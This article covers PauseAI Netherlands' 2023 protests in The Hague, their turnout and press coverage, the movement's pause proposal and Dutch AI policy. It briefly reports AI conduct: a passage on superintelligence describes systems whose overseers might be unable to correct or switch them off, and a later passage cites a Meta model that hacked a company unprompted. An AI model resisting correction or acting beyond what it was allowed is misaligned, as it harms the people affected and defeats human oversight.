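# PauseAI Netherlands protests in The Hague

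## PauseAI and its choice of The Hague

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to pause the training of the most capable AI systems until developers can show that they are safe. The pause would apply only above a set level of capability, and PauseAI wants it to be based on an international agreement. The movement began in the Netherlands. In 2023 its Dutch volunteers, PauseAI Netherlands, called two demonstrations in The Hague, the seat of the Dutch government. They called the first for 11 August on their own, and the second for 21 October as part of an international protest day. Most of the evidence about both comes from the organisers and covers their plans in more detail than what took place.

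### A Dutch beginning

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the movement in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Volpicelli (2023) wrote in Politico on 24 May, in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, that the group had launched a month earlier, which would be April. The two dates may mark different moments, since the group formed on the messaging app Discord before it protested in the street. Meindertsma was 31 and had put his job as chief executive of the software firm Ontola on hold. He traced his concern to a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Discord group had about 140 members at the time, and Meindertsma said that most people in PauseAI had a background in AI safety or worked in tech.

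On 23 May 2023 the group protested outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, where the company was hosting an event on AI. Volpicelli counted five people. One of them, Ruben Dieleman, worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to human survival, and another was a robotics student. In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2023) said it chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was racing Google and Anthropic to build more powerful systems. Meindertsma had also arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting was postponed.

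PauseAI's own list of past protests includes protests outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May, before the Brussels protest that PauseAI now describes as its first public action. Volpicelli also mentions protests in London and San Francisco. Brussels was probably the first protest that the Dutch founder's own circle held.

In 2023, PauseAI Netherlands was barely distinct from PauseAI as a whole. The movement had no legal entity of its own in the country until 13 February 2024, when Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation, was established, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. That was almost four months after the second protest in The Hague. The foundation's first financial year starts on the same date, so its accounts will not show what the 2023 protests cost or who paid for them.

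The foundation is the legal form of PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national groups. PauseAI describes its present structure as a federation in which a paid executive team sets strategy and a board approves the strategy and budget but stays out of daily operations. National groups run their own events, lobbying and press work. PauseAI offers them small grants, flyers and coaching in return for following the common strategy.

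All three PauseAI board members come from the Dutch side. Meindertsma chairs the board, and the *About Us* page marks the other two, Otto Barten and Michiel van den Ingh, as "NL". Yet the same page lists leaders for the United Kingdom and twelve other countries but none for the Netherlands. A sign-up page for a PauseAI protest in Amsterdam lists Benjamin Schmidt, who leads the German group, as its host. Dutch activity continued, and about 25 people came to a PauseAI protest in Amsterdam in December 2025 (PauseAI, 2025). But the country where the movement started seems to have supplied its founders and overseers without building a national chapter like those in France and Germany.

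### The worry, and the two texts behind it

The fear concerns superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Developers train a large model on data and feedback rather than writing its aims into it by hand, and they have no reliable way to check what it will pursue in circumstances unlike its training. If a system were more capable than its overseers and its aims differed from theirs, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and in the worst case humanity would not survive. Researchers call the work of preventing this "alignment", and Meindertsma told Volpicelli that progress there was lagging behind progress in AI itself. In its press release for Brussels, PauseAI said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and in its call for October it cited average estimates of between 14% and 40%.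 These figures are good evidence that many specialists were worried, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because nobody has a way to measure it.

PauseAI cited two public texts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By PauseAI's count, the letter had more than 27,000 signatures when the group went to Brussels. A one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI scientists followed at the end of May. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The statement appeared a week after the Brussels protest, so PauseAI could use it only in its call for the October protest, which quoted it in full (PauseAI, 2023).

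PauseAI's demand differs somewhat from both texts. The letter addressed the laboratories first and called for a pause of at least six months, whereas PauseAI's pause would last until a condition is met, with no fixed end date. The one-sentence statement proposes no policy, so a scientist could sign it while opposing any pause. The October call partly reflects this gap by urging companies that sign such statements to say openly that they would support a pause in principle.

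In its Brussels press release, PauseAI argues that governments must impose a pause because companies will not stop voluntarily, since whoever stops first loses ground to the others. Each government has a similar reason not to go first, so PauseAI asks governments to organise an international summit. By this reasoning, the Netherlands could not bring about a pause by itself, but the protesters could hope that the Dutch government would argue for one abroad.

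### Why The Hague

Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, but parliament and the ministries are in The Hague. PauseAI's guide for organisers recommends protesting at a place that fits the message, such as a company's headquarters, a parliament or a ministry. Brussels had Microsoft's lobbying office, but the Netherlands had no developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) on the scale of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Neither the August announcement nor the October call gives a reason for choosing The Hague, but it was probably because the state was the natural target for a protest.

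The Dutch parliament normally meets in the Binnenhof, a medieval complex in the old centre of The Hague, but it moved out in 2021 for a renovation expected to take years. The House of Representatives, the directly elected chamber, moved to the former foreign ministry on the Bezuidenhoutseweg, beside Central Station. The Senate moved to a historic house on the Lange Voorhout. A protest outside parliament in 2023 therefore had to be held at one of these temporary locations.

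The August protest was held at a different address, Wijnhaven. This is the name of a small area between the shopping streets and Central Station, and of a Leiden University building there. Leiden University's *Live blog* (2024) describes staff and students filling the building's indoor steps during a later protest against cuts to higher education. The August announcement gives the location only as "Wijnhaven", so the organisers may have meant either the street or the entrance to the university building.

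Wijnhaven adjoins Turfmarkt, where two towers house the Ministry of Justice and Security and the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. The Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport is around the corner. The Interior ministry was the relevant one for PauseAI, since the state secretary for digitalisation worked there in 2023. The temporary home of the House of Representatives was within walking distance but on the other side of the station, so Wijnhaven suited a protest aimed at ministers and civil servants better than one aimed at members of parliament.

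### How such a protest is made

The protests began with public calls to join. For the August protest, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate group working mostly on Australian policy, passed on the place, date and time (16:00 to 17:00) in its newsletter, with a sign-up link. For October, PauseAI's page listed "Den Haag" among the participating cities, also with a sign-up link. PauseAI's guide recommends announcing a protest on social media about two weeks ahead and again the day before. It also suggests writing to local AI safety groups and to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The guide describes the movement's usual method and does not record what the Dutch organisers did. At least part of it was written after the August protest, since one example is dated October 2023.

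The Dutch constitution protects the right to demonstrate, and organisers need no permit. Under the Public Assemblies Act (Wet openbare manifestaties), however, a municipality may require them to notify the mayor beforehand. Municipality of Zoetermeer's *Hold demonstration or protest action* describes what such a notice contains in a town next to The Hague. At least four days ahead, the organiser submits a name and address, the purpose, the date and times, the place or route, the expected number of people and the measures for keeping order. The mayor can then set conditions to protect health or traffic or to prevent disorder, but may not restrict a demonstration because of its message.

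Location matters more than usual for a demonstration in The Hague. The old centre is small and full of shops, offices and events, and the Municipality of The Hague warns in *Announce a demonstration* that there is less room to demonstrate there than elsewhere. Organisers who want to use the Malieveld, the large field near Central Station where the biggest Dutch rallies are held, must also contact the state forestry service. The procedure seems light for a small group. In a reply to another organisation's notice, the Municipality of The Hague (2024) wrote that the mayor saw no reason for restrictions, and attached its standard conditions.

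*Een goed begin is het halve werk* (2025), a Dutch legal article, explains that the mayor may order a demonstration to disperse if the organisers did not give a notice that the municipality requires. It adds that organisers do not always give one. Lawyers dispute this power, and researchers who evaluated the Act recommended removing the power because they thought that, under the constitution, a missing notice alone should not be enough to end a peaceful assembly.

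It is not known whether PauseAI Netherlands notified the mayor in 2023. PauseAI's guide has no step for contacting the authorities, which is perhaps understandable because it is meant for organisers in many countries. According to the sign-up page for the Amsterdam protest, the demonstration "will have a permit", which Dutch law does not require.

The rest of the guide's advice is about publicity. It tells organisers to send journalists a press release one or two days before the protest. The group had done press work from the start, and its Brussels release exists in Dutch and English. The guide also tells volunteers to hand out flyers near the site exactly a week before the protest, at the same hour, expecting the same people to pass by again. It says signs should be legible and free of swearing, which newspapers tend not to print. Anyone giving a speech is advised to prepare it, find a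 megaphone and have somebody film it.

The guide recommends close-ups and tight cropping for protest photographs, because they "make it feel more crowded". This is ordinary campaign practice, but it makes an organiser's pictures a poor basis for estimating attendance.

PauseAI also asks participants to accept an eight-point code of conduct, which it had already linked to in its call for Brussels. It asks protesters to refrain from physical and verbal aggression, treat police and bystanders with respect, report hazards and obey the law. They should follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety. PauseAI's reasoning is partly tactical, as it warns that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". It also asks people to talk about solutions as well as dangers, under the last point, "action over doom".

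Days after the Brussels protest, climate activists from Extinction Rebellion blocked a motorway near parliament in The Hague, and police used water cannon and arrested more than 1,500 people, as DW's *Netherlands* (2023) reported. Extinction Rebellion put the turnout at 7,000. The blockade made international news because it was large and broke the law. PauseAI's code ruled out breaking the law, and the group could not count on a large turnout after bringing five people to Brussels.

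## The demonstrations, their turnout and their press coverage

PauseAI called its first protest in the Netherlands, its home country, for Friday 11 August 2023, eleven weeks after its protest in Brussels. PauseAI's list of past protests has four in London in June and July, and none in the Netherlands before August.

### 11 August 2023

The protest at Wijnhaven ran from four to five, about when civil servants leave the nearby ministries for the weekend. It was a poor date for reaching politicians because parliament was in summer recess and the cabinet, which had resigned in July, stayed on only as a caretaker. PauseAI said the purpose was "to demand a pause on dangerous AI development", wording it also used for several other protests.

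The only account of the protest itself is a short one that allies of the organisers sent to their subscribers afterwards. Activists gave speeches, handed out flyers and talked with local residents. The account doesn't include a date, an attendance figure, speakers' names or the wording of any placards. PauseAI's list has no other Dutch protest that summer, so the account probably refers to this one.

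The protest at Wijnhaven very likely took place. PauseAI's index of its own pages marks a New York protest planned for July 2023 as cancelled, and the entry for The Hague has no such mark. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people attended.

According to the same account, the activists asked the Dutch government to make reducing the risks of AI a priority. This is a milder demand than a pause, because a minister could agree to it without halting AI development. The speeches may have included both demands, but no text or recording of them is available.

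The organisers also issued a press release in Dutch and English. No copy is available, although PauseAI may have put it on the protest's page, as it did in October. The release would be the best evidence of what the group wanted Dutch journalists to write, but it probably would not show how many people attended, because such releases normally go out before a protest.

### 21 October 2023

The second protest was part of PauseAI's first international protest day, eleven days before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The protest fell on a Saturday, when the ministries in The Hague are closed. The organisers listed Parliament Square as the London location but gave no exact location in The Hague.

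The organisers' texts give different numbers of participating countries because the list kept changing. In September, Campaign for AI Safety listed seven: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany. PauseAI's later press release listed eight, dropping Belgium and Italy and adding Australia, Canada and Denmark. The list at the top of the same page omits Israel and Germany but adds Boston as a second American city, for a total of seven cities in six countries.

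The list of six is probably the latest. Holly Elmore, who had led a protest at Meta's San Francisco office three weeks earlier, posted the same list on the eve of the protest day. Her post, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* (Elmore, 2023), also counted six countries. PauseAI seems to have updated its list and left the press release below it unchanged. The war that began on 7 October may explain why Jerusalem was dropped, but there is no obvious explanation for Berlin's removal.

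The Hague is on all three lists, including one made the day before the protest. The organisers were removing cities as plans fell through, so this is some evidence that the protest went ahead, but it doesn't prove that anyone turned up.

The texts written afterwards do not confirm that the protest in The Hague took place. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that the protests had happened and referred readers to LinkedIn for highlights and speeches, but it named no city. PauseAI's list of past protests has one line for the whole day. No photograph, attendance count or eyewitness report from The Hague is known. Judging by the lists, the protest there probably went ahead, but the evidence for it is weaker than for August.

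Claims about the size of the day's protests refer to all the cities together. PauseAI expected "the largest ever protest for an AI moratorium by a wide margin". Foot (2023), *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, a preview in the local London newspaper Westminster Extra, quoted a similar phrase from the activists, "biggest protest yet". The record was not hard to beat, since the movement was only five months old.

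### The protest days of 2024 and 2025

PauseAI held its next international protest day on Monday 13 May 2024, a week before the summit in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported for TIME that protests took place in thirteen countries and named six of them: the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024), on the news site DailyAI, reported protests in fourteen cities and named New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. Both figures can be correct, since one country may have had protests in two cities. PauseAI's press page also lists an article in Wired.

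Neither TIME nor DailyAI mentions the Netherlands, but together they leave seven countries unnamed. An early version of PauseAI's call (2024) listed only San Francisco and Berlin. These sources do not settle whether anyone demonstrated in The Hague that day.

Gordon reported that about 20 PauseAI protesters stood outside the British technology ministry in London and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". One man held a sign comparing the human race to Russian roulette. A year earlier, Volpicelli had noted a placard in Brussels that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". The Dutch protesters may have used similar slogans, since the groups share materials, but no written record of their slogans in The Hague survives.

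Two more rounds of international protests followed. PauseAI tied the first, in November 2024, to a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco, according to its sign-up page for a protest at a Canadian university (PauseAI, 2024). The second ran from 7 to 11 February 2025, around the Paris summit. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists Paris and New York among the cities, and the Stockholm organisers wrote of 17 other protests worldwide in PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)*. There is no sign of a protest in The Hague on either occasion, though with so many cities, a small one could easily have gone unrecorded.

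PauseAI's more recent index has separate entries for only two Dutch protests, The Hague in August 2023 and Amsterdam in December 2025. Each international protest day has a single entry for all cities, so a Hague protest on one of those days would not be listed separately. The index suggests that the Dutch group called no other protest of its own in The Hague during those two years.

### Amsterdam, and the growth elsewhere

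PauseAI's protests in the Netherlands are poorly documented. The best-documented one took place in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. PauseAI published a short report giving the date, the purpose and a turnout of around 25 people. The protesters addressed the Dutch government and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced AI chips. The turnout figure comes from the organisers, but it is believable because a group trying to impress would probably have claimed more.

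The Hague could have drawn more or fewer people in 2023 than Amsterdam did. The Amsterdam protest took place more than two years later, in a different city, and targeted a Dutch company. It also had a larger movement to draw on. In 2025, PauseAI reported chapters in 13 countries and more than 600 members, over four times as many as the Discord group had at the time of the Brussels protest. But the founders may have been able to call on more friends nearby in 2023.

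Eleven weeks after Amsterdam, on 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British group and several allies marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put turnout at "more than 300" in a press release dated the same day, but its later index lists "around 500". PauseAI does not explain the change or say how it arrived at either figure. The higher figure may rest on a better count, or it may have been exaggerated later. A gap that large for the movement's best-attended protest up to then is a reason for caution with its other figures. Even the lower figure is at least ten times the Amsterdam turnout.

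The crowds kept growing in 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that around 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November. On 5 December, PauseAI's Swedish group drew several hundred people to a square in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). The article is AI-written and second-hand, relying on the Swedish news service Omni, but it does not come from the organisers.

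No PauseAI protest in The Hague is known from 2026. PauseAI (2026) announced a demonstration outside the European Parliament in Brussels for 23 February, at the end of a three-day gathering of its chapters, with speeches and a large black box representing the opacity of AI systems. Dutch activists could reach Brussels by train in a few hours, and may have put some of the effort there that went into protesting in The Hague in 2023.

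### What the press covered

The Netherlands and Belgium section of PauseAI's press page lists coverage in the Dutch national dailies AD and NRC, the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer and the regional Leidsch Dagblad, as well as podcasts, a talk show and a debate night. The items that PauseAI describes are interviews, discussions or debates, usually with Meindertsma. NRC's 2024 piece was an interview with three members.

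None of the descriptions mentions a demonstration in The Hague, but two of the articles could have reported on one. PauseAI lists the AD article without a date or description, and it is unclear whether PauseAI's note about the three members also applies to a 2023 NRC article. AD is more likely than NRC to have reported on a small local protest because it has a regional edition for The Hague.

All six entries in the British section of the same page concern protests, and most come from local newspapers such as the Islington Tribune and the Camden New Journal. Protests in Britain brought the movement at least some local coverage, while journalists in the Netherlands seem to have been more interested in the founder. An interview probably explained the case for a pause to more readers than an hour of protest at Wijnhaven could, but it would not have shown a minister that people supported the cause.

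An older version of PauseAI's media list, from early 2024, names Politico and Euronews for the Brussels protest and several outlets for a protest outside OpenAI that February, but has nothing on The Hague. PauseAI could have left out a report in Dutch, since the list has no Dutch newspapers. Otherwise, one might expect any article about The Hague to appear, because the list even includes a cryptocurrency site. PauseAI's milestones also omit The Hague, going straight from Brussels to Bletchley Park in November 2023.

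Small numbers alone do not explain the lack of coverage. Politico sent a reporter to Brussels for five people. Also in The Hague, between ten and twenty Extinction Rebellion climate activists blocked the A12 motorway on 28 November 2026, some with their own cars. A reporter from the national news agency ANP was there, and the blockade received national coverage in Hart van Nederland's *Klimaatactivisten XR op twee locaties van de weg gehaald bij Den Haag* (2026), which describes the police dragging people off the road and taking at least one driving licence.

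That blockade may have been no bigger than PauseAI's protest at Wijnhaven. Reporters covered it because it closed a road and because, after years of blockades, they had come to expect something there. PauseAI's rule against breaking the law probably reduced its coverage somewhat, though articles about a blockade might have focused on the blockade instead of AI.

### Why the crowds were small

Opposition to the cause does not explain the low turnout well. In its October call, PauseAI cited polls in which more than 70% of people wanted to slow AI down. Just after the protest day, Campaign for AI Safety's newsletter included a British poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, in which 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The newsletter also included a request to sign a British petition for a worldwide moratorium on AI development. Signing takes a minute, but the petition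 had only 38 signatures at the start of August, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023), and 48 by late October. Many people seem to have supported a pause when polled, but either did not care enough to act or did not know about the petition.

Part of the difficulty is that the danger is disputed. DailyAI compared PauseAI with earlier movements against nuclear weapons, genetically modified food and climate change, and argued that world leaders accept those dangers more widely. People also weigh fears about future AI against benefits they already notice. Specialists disagree in public, too. Gordon contrasted the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, with the view of a third, Yann LeCun, that people are exploiting fear of the technology. Someone who hears both sides may reasonably wait and see.

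People do protest over more immediate harms. One of the London protesters in Gordon's report was a freelance writer who had lost work since ChatGPT arrived, although she said she came mainly because of the larger dangers. Turki (2026) reported in *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* that activists occupied a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam in November 2026 as part of a European campaign against new data centres. The protesters in The Hague, who were concerned about superintelligence, had no comparable site to occupy or decision to reverse.

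Organisation matters at least as much. On 8 November 2026, marchers in Amsterdam called on the Dutch government to take tougher action over Israel's war in Gaza, and the organisers counted 200,000 people. *Organisers say 200,000 join Amsterdam rally against Gaza war* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that fourteen groups called the march, including Amnesty International and Oxfam Novib. Such groups can write to their large existing memberships. PauseAI Netherlands had a sign-up link, a chat group and whatever its allies would pass on in their newsletters.

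The people the group could reach most easily may also have been hard to persuade to protest. In an October 2023 post, Elmore appealed to effective altruists, arguing that money or intellectual support could not replace turning up in person. This suggests that her readers were not used to demonstrating. Many of them probably thought that a donation or a research job did more good than an hour of protesting, and some of them may have been right.

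Protests in London grew from about 20 people in May 2024 to several hundred in February 2026, which shows that the subject can draw a crowd. AI had become far more capable in between and was affecting more people's work, but that was equally true in Amsterdam, where 25 people came. The London organisers also marched with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms of existing AI products, which brought in people who might not have come out for superintelligence alone. Extinction Rebellion has since taken up the subject in Britain and organised a march of hundreds with Pull the Plug in London on 5 December 2026. London is also a much larger city than Amsterdam and has the offices of several AI companies, so partners can't account for the whole difference. No comparable coalition is known to have formed around PauseAI's protests in the Netherlands.

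## What the protesters demanded and how Dutch policy compares

At Wijnhaven in August 2023, PauseAI asked the Dutch government to prioritize reducing AI risk but did not specify what ministers should do. Its later demands were more specific, and by December 2025 one concerned a decision the Netherlands partly controlled.

### From a priority to a condition of sale

PauseAI's call for the October 2023 protests made separate demands of three groups. It told policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, and wanted regulation and hardware restrictions to apply before training starts, arguing that a new capability is very hard to contain once it exists. It wanted companies to support a pause in principle, reasoning that many of their staff are frightened but locked in a race. It asked guests at the Bletchley Park summit to put safety before economic growth. The same text was used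 for San Francisco and Melbourne, and none of it was specific to the Netherlands.

PauseAI repeated all three demands almost word for word in its draft call for May 2024. DailyAI's *PauseAI demonstranten eisen een stop op het trainen van AI-modellen* (2024) instead describes the demand as a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, the threshold in the open letter of March 2023. The two versions are not equivalent, because someone who thinks that models slightly better than GPT-4 are nowhere near superintelligence could support a ban on superintelligence and still oppose a pause on those models.

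In Amsterdam in December 2025, PauseAI asked the Dutch government and ASML to stop supplying companies that pursue superintelligence. In August 2026, the campaign group WeMove Europe followed with a Dutch-language petition, *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!*, run jointly with PauseAI. It calls on the EU and its member states to lead a pause that lasts until developers can prove to independent inspectors that their systems are safe.

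### How the pause would work

PauseAI's October 2023 call linked to a longer proposal, which the group has revised several times since. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty signed by all UN member states. The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A developer would need the agency's approval before training a model above a certain size and again before releasing it. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

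A stricter rule would cover general systems more powerful than GPT-4, defined as models that have more than a trillion parameters, take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or are expected by their developers to outperform GPT-4. It would exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Training could go ahead only with a guarantee of safety. PauseAI does not explain what evidence would amount to a guarantee, which is a gap because nobody can test a model before it exists. The agency would have to judge from theory or from smaller models. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end.

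Enforcement relies on the size of large training runs. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 specialised chips costing about $10,000 each. Inspectors could look for such projects through electricity use, customs records, satellite images and visits to data centres, and insiders could report violations. PauseAI lists weaknesses in each method. For example, satellites can miss an underground site, and owners can disable the tracking in a chip.

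A later version, PauseAI (2025), used a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in place of the comparison with GPT-4, which scored roughly the same. It also asked for a faster treaty process in which no single country had a veto, but still wanted every country to agree. It is hard to see how a process could do both. The April 2026 version (PauseAI, 2026) would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the values its makers had given it.

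The threshold for the proposed pause has barely changed, but the pause would now stop much more work because AI has advanced. In 2023, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped a few projects at a few companies, whereas in late 2026 it would stop new training at every leading developer and many smaller ones.

### Why ASML gives a small country leverage

The Netherlands has no leading AI developer to restrain, but it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the best AI chips. These machines use light to project a chip's pattern onto silicon. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to a book arguing for a halt, estimates that replicating this supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. Outside PauseAI, the American newsletter Slow Boring also identified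 ASML as a possible answer to the complaint that nobody can regulate AI researchers worldwide.

PauseAI wants ASML to sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence in binding agreements, accept checks by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers. The last condition matters most because ASML does not sell to AI companies. It sells to chip manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which make chips for designers such as Nvidia, whose products end up in the data centres where developers train their models. Contracts would have to pass the obligation down that whole chain. PauseAI argues that medical and climate research could continue, since anybody who accepted the conditions could still buy.

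The government can already block exports of these machines, because ASML needs a permit for them. Refusing permits would slow the growth of computing power, but it would not switch off chips that companies already own. PauseAI points out that the machines have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded, and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". Using the switches to disable a friendly country's factories would be far more hostile than refusing a permit, and is hard to imagine without an international agreement.

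Experience with China is another reason for caution. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, describes the effect of existing export controls as contested, partly because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has reportedly made advanced circuits without the newest Western machines. PauseAI reports the same development but adds that many of SMIC's chips are faulty. The controls seem to delay China's progress, but it is uncertain by how much.

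Meindertsma also co-wrote *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide system for preventing dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. This system would not depend on one company, and Dutch export permits would be one of several controls.

### The polls, the risk estimates and the forecast

PauseAI's October 2023 press release cited over 70% support for slowing AI down and over 60% for government action to prevent superintelligence, without naming a pollster or country. The respondents were very probably American, because PauseAI's proposal describes similar figures, 64% and 69%, as the views of the US public, and the October figures closely match polls of Americans published that summer by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. The figures are decent evidence that a pause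 was popular in the United States, but they gave a Dutch minister no information about Dutch voters.

The same call described human extinction as "not only" possible "but also likely", although its 14% to 40% range is entirely below 50%. The lower figure probably comes from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up to 14%. The higher figure probably reflects a much smaller survey of people who work on AI risk, who probably chose that work because they think the risk is high. By May 2024 PauseAI had lowered the bottom of the range to 9%.

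The forecast Meindertsma cited has held up better. In the press release he said that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055, and that the average prediction was now 2026. He did not name the question, but the dates fit one on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI. That question sets a fairly low bar, requiring a single system to hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam, solve some language puzzles and learn an old video game. At the time, the forecast for a stricter Metaculus question, which also requires a robot to assemble a model car, was in the early 2030s.

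In late 2026 the best models outperform almost everybody at mathematics and do much of the programming at the companies that build them. For the easier question, 2026 was a good forecast, and certainly better than 2055. The press release did not define "human-level", but if it means able to do any job a person can, AI has not reached it.

### Objections and replies

Matt Clifford, who organised the Bletchley Park summit as the British prime minister's representative, said a pause in 2023 "would be premature", and he did not expect the summit to produce "hard controls". An early pause delays benefits and may use up political support before the danger is clear. Meindertsma replied that predictions had moved by decades within three years, so politicians should err on the side of caution. *Building the Pause Button* contains a better reply, which does not depend on any forecast. Even people who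 would not pause now may want to be able to pause later, and it takes years to build chip registers and agree on inspections.

Events have made Clifford's objection harder to defend. The August 2026 petition cites a Meta model that hacked a company. WeMove Europe counts this as the third case in a few weeks of an AI system doing something nobody had asked for. Such incidents support stricter testing and containment more directly than a halt to training, but they weaken the idea that loss of control is a distant concern.

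When Anthropic again raised the idea of a slowdown in 2026, a commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) objected that the company had not explained what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would decide. PauseAI's proposal partly answers this. Crossing a threshold would trigger the pause and the agency would decide, but development could resume only with a guarantee of safety, which PauseAI does not define.

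PauseAI largely agrees that one country cannot pause alone. Its proposal urges individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, but PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* treats a summit as the only route to a true pause. It cites as a precedent the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The comparison is limited because industry could replace those chemicals, while a developer that stops training has no substitute for a more capable model. PauseAI also warns that a badly implemented pause can backfire. This could happen if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on.

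It is unclear whether protest helps. PauseAI, whose main goal had been a summit, notes that the British government announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". The announcement came on 7 June 2023, about two weeks after a five-person protest in Brussels, and it is very unlikely that so small a protest prompted it. Small protests can also make a cause look marginal. The Dutch record contains no evidence that protests there helped the cause or made it look marginal, but nobody seems to have looked for any.

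### What the Dutch government did

The government had given its view of a pause six weeks before the protest at Wijnhaven, in Leijten and Van Huffelen's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2023). Renske Leijten, a Socialist Party MP, had asked about the open letter in March, and Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied on 27 June. Van Huffelen recognised the concerns but wrote that the letter was largely about the future, while AI was already affecting education and spreading disinformation, and that a pause would not solve those problems. This is true, but it does not answer the letter's argument that more capable systems would bring new dangers. Leijten may have encouraged the misunderstanding by asking about a pause in the *use* of advanced AI, when the letter was about a pause in training.

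The August demand for priority was partly met. In January 2024 the Dutch government (2024) published a vision on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and stressed the urgent need to act on the technology's opportunities and challenges. Parliament had asked for this vision before the protests, so the protests cannot have caused it. The government also did not give special weight to the danger that worried PauseAI. When MPs from GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing alliance, found the passage on artificial general intelligence too vague and asked for a strategy, the government promised to follow developments closely. Its reply is in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), a record from parliament's digital affairs committee.

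For the rest, the government relied on the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and must reduce any "systemic risks". The government wrote that these would include dangers from a model that showed signs of general intelligence. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is also one of PauseAI's thresholds. Above it, the Act imposes duties on developers, whereas PauseAI would forbid the training unless safety were guaranteed. The October 2023 demand for rules that stop superintelligence before training therefore remains unmet, although the EU now regulates the models concerned.

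Existential risk has not been the main concern of Dutch advisers. The Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises government and parliament on foreign policy, mentioned in a letter to the foreign minister on 17 June 2025 that some experts see AI as an existential danger (AIV, 2025). But it concentrated on democracy, the rule of law and the power of American technology companies. It asked for an international AI strategy that would use diplomacy to counter disruptive autonomous systems, as parliament had requested in a motion dated 14 May 2024.

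The cabinet produced such a strategy in 2026. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* is an undated interdepartmental document that was public by early July. Its three goals are competitiveness, less dependence on foreign suppliers, and responsible and safe use. The cabinet also wants to secure access to the most advanced models, which is hard to reconcile with stopping their development and close to the opposite of what PauseAI asked of summit guests. However, the Netherlands did sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged risks from losing control of AI.

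Two parts of the strategy are closer to PauseAI's position. The cabinet will work with like-minded countries to explore "compute governance", meaning oversight of the computing power behind AI, and will consider whether to set up a Dutch AI safety institute. Either could eventually help enforce a pause, but the stated purpose of exploring compute governance is to limit misuse and escalation.

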